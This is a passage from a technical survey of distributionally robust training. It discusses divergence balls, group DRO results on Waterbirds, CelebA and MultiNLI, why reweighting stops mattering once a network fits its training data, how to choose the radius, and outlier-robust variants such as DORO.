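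These savings are relative to exact robust training, not ordinary training. Training only the last layer also keeps the problem convex and makes large batches practical. The batch method can train a whole network unchanged, and the bounds on its bias still hold, but it is no longer guaranteed to reach the best model.

In these experiments, robust training mainly improved the log loss. On the digits, it lowered the worst subgroup's loss by 17.5% to 27% relative to ordinary training, but improved that subgroup's accuracy only slightly.

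### Worst-case error gives the same ranking

One reason for this difference is that the worst-case error over a divergence ball gives no new ranking of classifiers. Over a chi-squared ball, the worst-case error rises with the ordinary error until it reaches 100%, so the classifier with the lowest ordinary error also has the lowest worst-case error. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) prove this for f-divergences in general, both on a sample and on $P$, in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* If every available classifier has a worst-case error of 100%, they are all tied on this measure.

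Suppose classifier A gets half of a 10% group wrong and everything else right, and classifier B gets a random 6% of all examples wrong. Their ordinary errors are 5% and 6%. If the group grows to half of the data, A's error rises to 25% and B's stays at 6%, so a modeller worried about this group should choose B. At radius 0.889, the smallest that allows this shift, the worst-case error is 34.1% for A and 37.7% for B. A's is lower because the ball also contains distributions that concentrate on B's errors, wherever they occur. A modeller who uses worst-case error to choose a setting such as the strength of a penalty will therefore make the same choice as with ordinary validation error.

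Because the error rate changes in jumps, training usually minimises a smoother substitute such as the log loss, which also depends on the model's confidence. Hu and colleagues' Theorem 2 extends the equivalence to such losses under strong conditions. The model class must include every possible function of the input, the modeller must know $P$ exactly, and $f$ must be differentiable. The loss must also treat the labels symmetrically and be classification-calibrated, meaning that minimising its average leads to the most likely label. The logistic, hinge and cross-entropy losses qualify. Under these conditions, at least one robust solution predicts the most likely label under $P$ for almost every input, as ordinary training does.

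The argument is simplest with two labels. If a model favours the less likely label for some input, its loss is higher on the more likely label. Reversing the sign of the model's score for that input swaps the two losses, so the higher loss now occurs less often. Losses above any given threshold therefore become no more frequent, and the worst-case loss cannot rise.

The model's confidence can still change. Suppose one of two labels has a probability of 70% for every input. With the log loss, ordinary training predicts 70%. At radius 0.05, the worst distribution in the ball lowers the label's share to 55.5%, and robust training predicts that instead, which leaves the decision the same. At any radius above 0.095, the ball includes an even split, and robust training gives both labels 50%.

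In practice, model classes are limited, so the robust and ordinary models can make different decisions. Theorem 3 covers this case for models with a single numerical output, including neural networks. Any stationary point of robust training (parameters where the gradient is zero) is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which grows faster where the original loss is already high.

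In the four-example batch, the threshold is $-1.10$, so the weights are proportional to $\ell+1.10$. An ordinary gradient step on the steeper loss $(\ell+1.10)^2/3.5$ uses exactly the same weighted gradient. The threshold moves as the model changes, so the modeller knows the right steeper loss only at the end of training.

If the original loss depends only on the score for the correct label and is convex and classification-calibrated, the steeper loss is also convex and classification-calibrated, as long as examples on the decision boundary keep some weight. For the logistic loss and a chi-squared ball, this means the threshold must be below $\log 2\approx0.69$, the loss on the boundary. With a KL ball, the condition always holds. Hu and colleagues conclude that robust training still aims at the best classifier for the training distribution, but with a loss that is more sensitive to outliers.

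Theorem 3 does not imply that robust and ordinary training produce the same model. Robust training identified more of the rare cases than ordinary training in both the HIV experiment (positive cases) and the Reuters experiment (economics cases). A steeper loss can have this effect when a linear model can't fit every example, but it does not guarantee a lower error rate under a shift.

Robust training usually did not reduce classification error in Hu and colleagues' own tests. They trained linear classifiers on eight datasets with a KL radius of 0.5 and averaged the results over 50 random splits. Robust training had a higher ordinary error than ordinary training on all eight, by between 0.1 and 5.6 percentage points. Its error under the worst change in the mix of classes within the same radius was higher on five datasets, lower on two and equal on one. When they evaluated the models by log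 loss instead, each method did best on the objective it had minimised.

### When one model is best at every quantile

In regression, the training loss is often also the loss that matters, so the mismatch between log loss and error rate does not arise. The robust and ordinary solutions can still coincide. This happens when one model has the lowest loss at every quantile, including the median and the 90th percentile. Every worst-case loss over a divergence ball depends only on these quantiles and never falls when they rise, so that model is best at every radius and for every $f$.

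Linear regression with a correct model is an example. Suppose $Y=x^\top\theta^*+\varepsilon$, where for each $x$ the noise is symmetric around zero and larger errors are less likely than smaller ones. With other parameters $\theta$, the prediction error is $\varepsilon+c$, where $c=x^\top(\theta^*-\theta)$. For noise of this kind,

$$P(|\varepsilon+c|\le t)\le P(|\varepsilon|\le t)\quad\text{for every } t.$$

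With normal noise of standard deviation 1, for example, 68% of errors are within 1 of zero if the line is correct, but only 48% are if it is off by 1. Because the inequality holds at each $x$ separately, it holds for any distribution of inputs, even if the noise is larger for some inputs than others.

Minimising the average loss on $P$ and minimising the worst-case loss then give the same line. For squared error and normal noise, that line has an average loss of 1 and a worst-case loss of 3 at radius 1. Robust training cannot reduce the worst-case loss, because no other line has a lower one, but the modeller can still use the ball to work out how high the loss could go.

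The result applies to $P$, not to a sample from it. With limited data the two methods give different estimates, and Lam and Wang found that the shape of the noise determines which is more accurate.

The conditions also exclude the cases for which robust training seems most useful. If a variable has a different effect in 5% of cases, a single line is wrong for some inputs, and no line is best at every quantile. Asymmetric noise can make the result fail even when the line is correct. In classification, as the 70% example shows, robust training can change a model's predicted probabilities even when they were exactly right.

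### Networks that fit every training example

Large networks often nearly memorise the training set, which leaves almost no loss to reweight. A model trained on the average loss is then already nearly optimal for the robust training objective, even if it does badly on new examples from a rare group.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* using group DRO, which minimises the highest average loss among groups that the modeller has labelled in advance. Group DRO considers fewer shifts than a divergence ball but has the same problem. Their smallest group has 56 of the 4,795 training images, so if the average loss over all the images is 0.0001, that group's average loss is at most 0.0086.

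The algorithm keeps one weight per group. After computing the loss on examples from a group, it multiplies the group's weight by an exponential function of that loss and rescales all the weights to sum to 1. It then takes a gradient step scaled by the group's weight. This adds less than 5% to the running time of ordinary training. For convex losses, the gap to the best possible worst-group loss shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps.

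They used three tasks in which a misleading feature usually predicts the label. In each, the groups are the combinations of label and feature.

- Waterbirds consists of photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the smallest group is the 56 waterbirds on land.
- CelebA consists of 162,770 training photographs of celebrities. The model has to tell blond from dark hair, and only 1,387 photographs show blond men.
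- MultiNLI consists of 206,175 training pairs of sentences. The model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" often accompany contradictions, and only 1,521 pairs combine such a word with an implication.

Sagawa and colleagues started from standard pretrained networks, ResNet50 for images and BERT for text, and trained them further in three ways. The first used standard settings until the models fitted the training data. The second used a much stronger penalty on the size of the parameters, 10,000 times the usual one for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA. The third stopped training early. These are the accuracies on test data:

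| Task and training | Average, ordinary | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
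| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5% | 82.0% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard settings, every model was at least 99% accurate on the training data, even on its worst group. Group DRO left worst-group test accuracy unchanged on CelebA and barely changed it on MultiNLI, but raised it by 17 points on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues nevertheless conclude that group DRO brought no improvement with these settings. The Waterbirds gain may have occurred because a model with perfect accuracy can still have nonzero loss, so the group weights could have influenced the network before the losses became negligible.

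When a strong penalty or early stopping prevents a perfect fit, the model has to trade some examples off against others, and ordinary training sacrifices accuracy on the rare group. With the strong penalty, ordinary training reached 35.7% training accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. The penalty also made training accuracy a better predictor of test accuracy. On the image tasks, regularisation alone made ordinary training worse for the rare groups, so the gain came from combining it with group DRO. On MultiNLI, early stopping helped but a stronger penalty did not.

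Comparing the two methods under the same regularisation exaggerates the benefit of group DRO, because nobody would choose a setting in which ordinary training gets 6.7%. Sagawa and colleagues also searched over penalties and stopping times for each method separately. They included a simpler alternative that draws examples from every group equally often. The worst-group accuracies were then as follows:

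| Task | Ordinary | Equal group sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On the image tasks, equal sampling gave most of the improvement. The remaining gap on CelebA is 5.6 points, and the two figures have standard deviations of 2.8 and 2.3 points, so it could be due to chance. On MultiNLI, equal sampling did worse than ordinary training, while group DRO gained 11 points. The group DRO figures for the image tasks also include an adjustment for overfitting, which adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ training examples. The adjustment is larger for small groups because they tend to have a larger gap between training and test loss. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, the adjustment raised the worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered the average from 96.6%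 to 93.7%.

For convex losses, training with some fixed set of group weights gives the same model as group DRO, but finding those weights requires solving the robust problem first. This equivalence can fail for non-convex losses. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with two examples, in which the robust solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6 and every fixed weighting gives a worst-case loss of 1.0.

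### Why the weights stop mattering

Many different networks can fit the training data perfectly, so the robust objective alone does not determine which one training will reach. Some of these networks might do better on rare groups, but Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that, under certain conditions, unequal weights do not lead training towards them.

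The simplest case is a linear model with squared error and more parameters than examples. Each gradient step changes the parameters by

$$-\eta\sum_{i=1}^n q_i\,(x_i^\top\theta-y_i)\,x_i,$$

where $\eta$ is now the step size. Whatever the weights are, this is a combination of the training inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$. The total change since the start of training is therefore also such a combination. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one combination fits every example. Any training run that reaches zero loss must end there, even if its weights changed at every step.

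Training from zero on two examples with inputs $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$, each with target value 1, ends at $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac23)$ whether the second example has half of the weight or 99% of it. The weights affect only how fast each example's error disappears. The weights also need not become equal as the fit improves. If all four losses in the earlier batch were a thousand times smaller, a chi-squared ball would still give the same weights, but the gradients would be close to zero.

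Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. If the weights on the training examples settle at positive values and the step size is small, the difference between the final predictions of the reweighted and ordinary networks approaches zero as the width grows.

The logistic loss never reaches zero, so the parameters grow without limit and only their direction matters. Zhai and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers whose example weights settle at positive values, both methods converge to the direction of the max-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the closest training examples. The theorem may not cover CVaR and large chi-squared balls, because they give some examples no weight. The argument for squared error still covers them if training reaches zero loss.

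A weak penalty does not change much. Suppose a wide network is trained with reweighted squared error and a penalty on the distance from its initial parameters, and its average training loss falls below $\epsilon$. Its predictions then differ from those of a network trained without reweighting or a penalty by at most a constant times $\sqrt\epsilon$. So reweighting can make a large difference only if the penalty visibly worsens the fit to the training data, which agrees with the pattern in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments.

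Zhai and colleagues illustrate the theory with a 784-parameter linear model and only six images, five of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1. Ordinary training, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters, both without a penalty and with a weak one. When they made the penalty 100 times as strong, the training loss stayed above zero and the three models differed. These results match the theory, but the experiment is too small to be evidence about practical networks.

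The theory also assumes that training continues indefinitely and that the network is wide enough to behave like a linear model. In practice, training stops after a finite time, and networks learn new features as they train, which the linear approximation leaves out. These differences may matter for the Waterbirds result with standard settings. However, Zhai and colleagues cite two large comparisons on realistic data in which methods of this kind mostly failed to beat ordinary training, even with early stopping. The three tasks of Sagawa and colleagues are more favourable, since the group labels match the misleading feature exactly.

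The training examples, the starting point and the shape of the loss still determine the final model if the weights do not. Zhai and colleagues therefore suggest collecting or generating more data, or starting from a better pretrained network. They also suggest losses that require a larger margin for small groups, or whose tails fall more slowly than those of the logistic loss, so that the weights still affect the direction of a linear classifier.

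More recent theory has begun to cover non-convex models. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, note that most guarantees for DRO still apply only to convex problems. They give an efficient algorithm for training a single artificial neuron with squared error, known groups and arbitrary errors in the labels. On the mix of groups that is worst for the best possible neuron, the trained neuron's loss is at most a constant times the best neuron's loss on its worst group, plus a small error $\epsilon$. The proof requires the inputs in every group to be well spread out and without extreme values, and it needs of order $d/\epsilon^2$ examples per group for $d$ parameters, up to logarithmic factors. With that many examples and errors in the labels, the neuron generally cannot fit every example, so the group weights continue to matter. The guarantee does not extend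 to networks that fit all their training data.

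## Which shifts a ball of a given radius contains

The guarantee covers later data only if their distribution lies inside the ball. A radius is hard to interpret on its own, but the divergence has a simple formula for several common kinds of change.

### When one group replaces the whole population

Suppose all later examples come from a subpopulation that makes up a share $\alpha$ of the training distribution. The density ratio is then at most $1/\alpha$. Because it averages 1, its square averages at most $1/\alpha$, so

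$$D_{\chi^2}(Q\|P)=\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}_P[L^2]-1\big)\le\tfrac12\Big(\frac1\alpha-1\Big).$$

The two sides are equal if the group doesn't overlap with the rest of the data. The right-hand side is therefore the smallest radius at which the ball contains every subpopulation of share $\alpha$. It is 0.5 for half of the data, 4.5 for a 10% group and 49.5 for a 1% group. A ball of radius $\rho$ contains every subpopulation with a share of at least $1/(1+2\rho)$, which is a third at radius 1. A shift that only raises a group's share needs a much smaller radius. If a 10% group doubles to 20%, the divergence is 0.056.

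A chi-squared ball chosen to protect 10% groups also contains more extreme shifts. At radius 4.5, a 1% group can grow to 31% of the data, a density ratio of 31. CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ also protects 10% groups but caps the ratio at 10, so it gives a tighter bound. For the classifier with 5% error, the upper bound on error under shift is 50% with CVaR and 70% with the chi-squared ball.

### Inputs that never occur in training

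Suppose a kind of input has probability $p$ under $P$ and $q$ under $Q$. The divergence is then at least $(q-p)^2/(2p(1-p))$, however the rest of the distribution changes. For $q = 0.01$, this minimum is 50 when $p$ is one in a million and 5,000 when $p$ is one in a hundred million. For any fixed $q > 0$, it grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so every $Q$ in a finite ball gives zero probability to inputs that are impossible under $P$.

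Duchi and Namkoong define the ball to include only distributions that are absolutely continuous with respect to the training distribution, meaning that they give zero probability to any set of inputs that has zero probability in training. This restriction applies to KL and to every other divergence whose $f$ grows faster than a straight line. Balls based on transport distances, such as the Wasserstein distance, can contain distributions that include new inputs.

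The training sample imposes a stricter version of the same limit, because robust training can only reweight examples that it contains. In one of their experiments, Duchi and Namkoong replaced up to 10% of 60,000 handwritten digits with typed ones and trained linear classifiers on features from a neural network. They used a radius of 50, which admits every subpopulation down to about 1%. These are the error rates on typed digits:

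| Typed share of training data | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.35% | 16.78% |
| 0.1% | 12.14% | 10.40% |
| 1% | 6.01% | 5.18% |
| 1.67% | 5.07% | 3.82% |
| 10% | 2.10% | 0.61% |

When the training data had no typed digits to reweight, robust training made little difference overall and raised the error on typed sixes from 35.6% to 38.4%. When 10% of the training digits were typed, it cut the error by 71%. A ball of this radius still lets a group that makes up 0.1% of the data grow to 32%, so the gain at 0.1% is consistent with the 1% limit.

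### A change in the average

Many shifts change the typical value of a feature instead of the mix of groups. Take a feature that is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and let its mean rise from 0 to $\delta$. The density ratio is $L(x)=e^{\delta x-\delta^2/2}$, and its square averages $e^{\delta^2}$ under $P$. Therefore

$$D_{\chi^2}(Q\|P)=\tfrac12\big(e^{\delta^2}-1\big).$$

The divergence is 0.14 for a shift of half a standard deviation, 0.86 for one, 26.8 for two and about 4,050 for three. For the classifier with 5% error, the limit on its error reaches 100% at radius 9.5, which corresponds to $\delta=1.73$, so a ball large enough to contain a larger shift gives no information about the error.

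This is partly because the ball contains many other distributions. Under a mean shift of 1.73, a classifier's error can rise from 5% to at most 53%, which happens if it fails on exactly the highest 5% of values. A modeller who knew the form of the shift could use that tighter upper limit.

A change in spread can move the distribution out of the ball sooner. If the mean stays at 0 and the standard deviation becomes $s$, the squared density ratio averages $1/(s\sqrt{2-s^2})$. The divergence is only 0.057 at $s=1.2$, but it is infinite at $s=\sqrt2$ because extreme values become too much more common, even though the two distributions have the same support. The KL divergence stays finite for every $s$.

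A cap on the density ratio is stricter still. In *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) studied how similar treated and untreated people must be to be compared reliably. They point out that if a feature is normally distributed in both groups, the density ratio can be bounded in both directions only if the two distributions are identical. For a pure change in the mean, even the one-sided cap behind CVaR fails at every $\alpha$, though the violation can be tiny. With $\alpha=0.1$ and a shift of half a standard deviation, the ratio exceeds 10 only for values more than 4.9 standard deviations above the training mean, which have a probability of less than one in 100,000 under $Q$.

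### Many features at once

If the features are independent under both distributions, the density ratio is the product of the ratios for the separate features. The averages of their squares multiply too:

$$1+2D_{\chi^2}(Q\|P)=\prod_{j=1}^d\big(1+2D_{\chi^2}(Q_j\|P_j)\big).$$

A shift of half a standard deviation in one normal feature has a divergence of 0.14. The same shift in each of 100 independent features has a divergence of $\tfrac12(e^{25}-1)$, or about $3.6\times10^{10}$. At radius 4.5, the ball contains a shift of up to 1.5 standard deviations if there is one feature. If all features shift equally, the limit for each is 0.15 standard deviations with 100 features and 0.015 with 10,000.

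D'Amour and colleagues prove a related result without assuming normal distributions. Suppose half of the people in a study received a treatment, and everyone's chance of receiving it, given their features, was between 10% and 90%. If the features are independent and have standard deviation 1, the gap between the two groups' means, averaged over the features, is at most 0.27 for 100 features and 0.027 for 10,000.

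Real features are correlated, which can raise or lower the divergence a shift produces. Suppose two neighbouring pixels are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.9. If both become brighter by half a standard deviation, the divergence is 0.15, about the same as for a single pixel. If one becomes brighter and the other darker by that amount, the divergence is 74. A change in lighting may therefore stay within a moderate ball if the training images already vary in brightness, while a new camera that adds slight noise to each pixel separately may fall far outside it.

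So the number of pixels doesn't reliably indicate the divergence. Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Importance Sampling*, make this point about a method that estimates averages under one distribution by reweighting samples from another. The number of samples it needs depends on the average squared density ratio. In the linear models with normal noise that they analyse, this average depends on an intrinsic dimension, which can be small even with a huge number of variables.

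For text, the KL divergence gives a rough idea of the size of the problem. It adds up over the words of a document, even if the words depend on each other. *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs* (2020) includes an inequality that turns this sum into a minimum for the chi-squared divergence:

$$D_{\chi^2}(Q\|P)\ge\tfrac12\big(e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|P)}-1\big).$$

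If a change in style adds an average of 0.01 per word to the KL divergence, the total for a 1,000-word document is 10, and the chi-squared divergence is at least 11,000. If documents on one topic rise from 10% to 20% of the data and nothing else changes, both divergences are at most 0.056, however long the documents are. Divergence balls over whole documents or images are therefore much better suited to changes in the mix of familiar kinds of example than to small changes that affect every example.

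### Large shifts in the data can be small shifts in the loss

The expected loss of a fixed model depends only on how often each loss value occurs. If the distribution of loss values under $Q$ is within $\rho$ of the one under $P$, the limit on the expected loss holds even when $Q$ itself lies outside the ball. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) uses the fact that the divergence between two distributions of a model's scores is never greater than the divergence between the underlying data distributions.

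Cauchois and colleagues cite rebuilt test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, on which error rates rose by 50% to 100%. If a classifier's error rate doubles from 5% to 10%, the divergence between the old and new distributions of its errors is only 0.026, but the divergence between the old and new distributions of images may be very large or infinite.

A modeller can't simply set the training radius to 0.026, though, because that figure describes one classifier, and another may do much worse on the same images. Calculating the figure also requires labelled examples from after the shift.

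### What data can reveal about the radius

Training data alone cannot determine how far the later distribution $Q$ will be from the training distribution $P$, because the examples come from $P$ and the same $P$ is compatible with every possible $Q$. A dataset from several hospitals or years shows how much conditions varied in the past, but a modeller has to assume that past variation is a guide to the future.

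Unlabelled inputs from the new setting can also help estimate the divergence. If a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones correctly identifies 99% of each, the two-category formula above gives a divergence of at least 48.5. A classifier's failure to tell them apart is weaker evidence that the divergence is small, since a better classifier might succeed.

Estimating the divergence itself requires the density ratio, and large divergences are hard to measure from a small sample. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) relates the divergence to the effective sample size, a measure of how many ordinary examples a reweighted sample is worth. In large samples, $n$ examples from $P$ reweighted towards $Q$ are worth about

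$$\frac{n}{1+2D_{\chi^2}(Q\|P)}.$$

A training set of 10,000 examples has an effective size of 1,000 at a divergence of 4.5, the same as the number of examples in a 10% group. The effective size is never below 1, so a divergence estimated from the weights of 1,000 examples cannot exceed 499.5, even if the true divergence is infinite.

An estimate from unlabelled inputs also misses changes in the relation between inputs and labels. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) estimates the shift in the inputs from data and assumes a radius for the shift in the labels given the inputs. In Duchi and Namkoong's rotated-plane simulation, the inputs had the same distribution at every angle, so an estimate from inputs alone would be zero, even though a rotation of 90 degrees has a divergence of 1.78, all of it from the labels.

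### Choosing a radius without target data

Duchi and Namkoong say the most important limitation of their method is the lack of guidance on choosing the ball. They offer two heuristics for choosing both the radius and the divergence parameter $k$.

In the first heuristic, the modeller sorts the training data by outcome and cuts them into five equal groups. The modeller then sets aside a fifth of each group, trains on the rest with various settings and keeps the model with the lowest loss on its worst held-out group. Each group is a subpopulation with a 20% share, so it has a divergence of 2 from the full data. This heuristic relies on high or low outcomes being a reasonable stand-in for whatever shift will occur. The second heuristic applies when the modeller has a small extra sample from a group on which models do worse than average. The modeller picks the settings with the lowest loss on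 that sample.

Duchi and Namkoong tested the heuristics in simulated regressions with 1,000 training examples and two input variables. In one simulation, the inputs were meant to have different effects in a minority group that made up 10% of the examples, although the paper lists identical effects for both groups, presumably by mistake. The five-group method reduced the minority's loss and increased the average loss very little.

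In the other simulation, a hidden variable $G$ between 0 and 1 determined the effects of the inputs, and the target group had $G=0$, a value that never occurred exactly in training. The five-group method gave a somewhat conservative model. Using an extra sample of 100 examples with $G=0.5$ led to good results for the target group and only slightly worse average performance, which is encouraging because the sample came from a different group. But about 7% of the training examples had $G$ below 0.1, so cases similar to the target group were not especially rare. Both tests also used simulated data with a hidden group structure, which the heuristics are designed for.

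Another approach uses expert knowledge. *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) derives both the radius and a separate weight for each feature from expert estimates of how likely each feature is to shift. For numerical features, it assumes that shifts follow a Laplace distribution centred on zero, so increases and decreases are equally likely. The paper reports strong performance even when the estimates are imprecise. Similarly, Hu and colleagues suggest choosing the divergence according to how concentrated the shift is likely to be, and using KL for shifts towards small categories.

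A radius that is somewhat too small weakens the guarantee without removing it. Cauchois and colleagues study prediction sets, which list several possible answers and should contain the right one with a chosen probability. Suppose a modeller builds sets to contain the right answer 95% of the time for any shift within a chi-squared radius of 0.1. If the true divergence is 0.5, their formula still guarantees about 90% coverage in large samples. They call their method for estimating a plausible radius "still heuristic".

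A radius that is much too large also hurts performance. In simulations, *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) compares DRO with robust satisficing, which sets a tolerable loss instead of a radius. Robust satisficing could do better when the DRO radius was well below the true shift, and DRO did better once its radius was large enough to cover the shift. DRO's results got worse again as the radius grew further.

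### Setting the radius from the smallest group

In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) assume a minimum size for the groups they want to protect, so they don't have to guess a general shift. They study services that retrain on data from their own users. If a group gets poor results, some of its members leave, so the next training set contains fewer examples from that group and the model may serve it even worse.

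In their model, the expected number of users in group $k$ changes from one round to the next according to

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)}=\lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(\mathcal{R}_k)+b_k.$$

Here $\mathcal{R}_k$ is the group's expected loss, $\nu$ is the share of users who stay at that loss, and $b_k$ is the number of new users. Ordinary training can make this process unstable even when it starts out fair. Suppose two equal groups have true values of $-1$ and 1, the model predicts a single number with squared error, and a share $e^{-\mathcal{R}_k}$ of each group stays. A prediction of 0 gives both groups the same loss. But if one group becomes slightly larger, the prediction moves towards its value and more of its members stay. Each round multiplies a small difference in group size by $3/e\approx1.10$.

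If robust training keeps a group's loss low enough, the group retains enough users to stay in the ball. For example, suppose a fifth of new users belong to the group, every group retains less than 90% of its users, and the aim is to keep the group's share above 10%. If the group starts above 10% and the total number of users is at most ten times the number of new users per round, it is enough for the group to retain 80% of its users. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that such conditions are hard to check in practice.

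Their radius is larger than necessary. They define the divergence without the factor of one half and set the radius to $(1/\alpha-1)^2$, which is 81 for a 10% group, but the exact value under that definition is $1/\alpha-1$, or 9. Their formula for the training objective then uses this radius with the halved divergence, which effectively doubles the radius. If the smallest group's share is set to 20%, the resulting objective covers every subpopulation down to about 3%.

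A simulation used that 20% setting with two groups, 1,000 new users per group in each round and a linear classifier. The best classifier for one group was 50% accurate on the other, but a compromise classifier worked well for both. The minority's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds in most runs with ordinary training, but stayed at about 80% with robust training. In a separate test with a minority share of 1%, the minority's accuracy was 75%.

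The other experiment tested autocomplete systems for tweets. Hashimoto and colleagues trained simple models that predict each word from the previous one on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, with the African-American share ranging from 10% to 90%. They collected 1,000 responses from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who each retyped ten tweets from one of the two groups. The workers then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system.

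Hashimoto and colleagues used these answers to simulate how the user population would develop. Robust training raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.7 to 0.85, with a slight decrease for the majority. The workers' comments suggest they especially valued correct completions of slang.

This result supports the idea that robust training can help a group nobody has labelled, but it is weaker evidence about real users. The experiment grouped workers by the tweets they retyped, regardless of the dialect they spoke. Retention was measured by what workers said they would do, and the changes over time were simulated. Hashimoto and colleagues also advise against using the method for high-stakes decisions such as loans or college admissions, because the groups that the ball protects may differ from those that have suffered discrimination.

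## What the protection costs, and narrower sets of shifts

A ball large enough to contain the expected shift also contains many shifts that will never occur. Robust training guards against all of them, which usually worsens average performance on the training distribution. A narrower set can make this drop smaller, but it only helps if it contains the real shift.

### The trade on real data

In Duchi and Namkoong's digit experiment, distributionally robust training lowered the error on typed digits but raised the error on handwritten ones by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points compared with ordinary training. The handwritten error stayed below 1%.

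Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the share of typed digits in later data. With 1% typed digits in the training data, robust training lowered the error on typed digits by 0.83 points, but it lowers the overall error only if typed digits later make up more than about 11% to 19% of the data. With 10% typed digits in training, that threshold is about 6% to 12%, so robust training barely raises the overall error even if the mix stays the same.

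The gains also varied between digits. With 1% typed digits, the error on typed nines fell from 10.73% to 5.81%, while the error on typed sixes stayed at 7.97%. Typed threes are easy to classify, and robust training slightly raised the error on them when the share of typed digits was smallest. Duchi and Namkoong suspect that the effects were not always strong because the typed test digits differ from the worst case the method optimises for.

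Their second task was to predict the rate of violent crime in a community from 122 attributes. They split 2,118 communities at random 50 times, training on 1,800 and testing on the other 318, with absolute error as the loss. They compared a chi-squared ball with standard penalties on parameter size. The robust models had a similar or slightly higher median error and a much lower maximum error. As the radius grew from 0.001 to 10, the median rose slowly and the maximum kept falling. The maximum in each test depends on a single community, but averaging over 50 splits makes the pattern more credible.

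In the third task, robust training appeared to involve no trade-off. The data were photographs of 120 dog breeds, with 100 training images per breed. Duchi and Namkoong trained one classifier per breed to separate it from all the others, and counted a prediction as correct if the true breed was among the five highest scores. On each model's hardest breed, accuracy was 17% with robust training and 3% with ordinary training, below the 4.2% expected from random guessing. Robust training also raised overall accuracy, from 28% to 38%. Duchi and Namkoong caution that this overall gain makes it hard to draw conclusions from the experiment, and conjecture that robust training acted as a regulariser at the smaller radii.

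Class imbalance may be another reason. Each of the 120 classifiers had 100 positive examples and 11,900 negative ones. A chi-squared ball of radius 10, the best value they found, lets the positive share rise from 0.8% to 41%. Giving the positives more weight by hand might have produced much of the same gain.

### Restricting the reweighting

The worst distribution in a divergence ball can concentrate on any set of high-loss examples, even if they have nothing else in common. Real shifts usually follow a recognisable attribute, such as age, region or season. In 2021, Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig proposed a parametric adversary, a reweighting rule with a limited number of adjustable parameters, which can only produce shifts of a certain form.

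A simple rule can shift only the mean of one normally distributed feature. As in the earlier mean-shift example, this gives a much tighter limit on a classifier's error than a chi-squared ball does, but it holds only if the real shift has this form. A more flexible rule covers more shifts, but it brings back some of the conservatism and can make training harder.

### Mislabelled examples

A good model has a high loss on a mislabelled example, so robust training gives that example extra weight. A small group with high losses gains weight whether it is a neglected minority or a set of mislabelled examples.

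In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) studied this problem on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. They trained a small neural network on 5,049 cases and measured its lowest accuracy across four overlapping groups defined by race and sex. CVaR and chi-squared training both did worse than ordinary training, and their accuracy fluctuated from one pass through the data to the next. The robust training loss fell steadily throughout, so the optimiser was not the cause.

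They then removed the 1,000 training cases with the highest losses, 200 at a time, retraining between rounds. Both robust methods became stable and accurate. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ordinary training performed almost as well as before, but the robust methods again became much worse. Flipping the labels gives stronger evidence than removing high-loss cases, because the removal may also discard genuine cases that are hard to predict.

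Their remedy, DORO, discards a fraction $\epsilon$ of each batch before it computes the robust loss. With 1,000 examples per batch and $\epsilon=0.5\%$, it drops the five highest losses and applies CVaR or the chi-squared formula to the other 995. The theory assumes that the training data are a mixture

$$P_{\text{train}}=(1-\epsilon)P+\epsilon\widetilde P,$$

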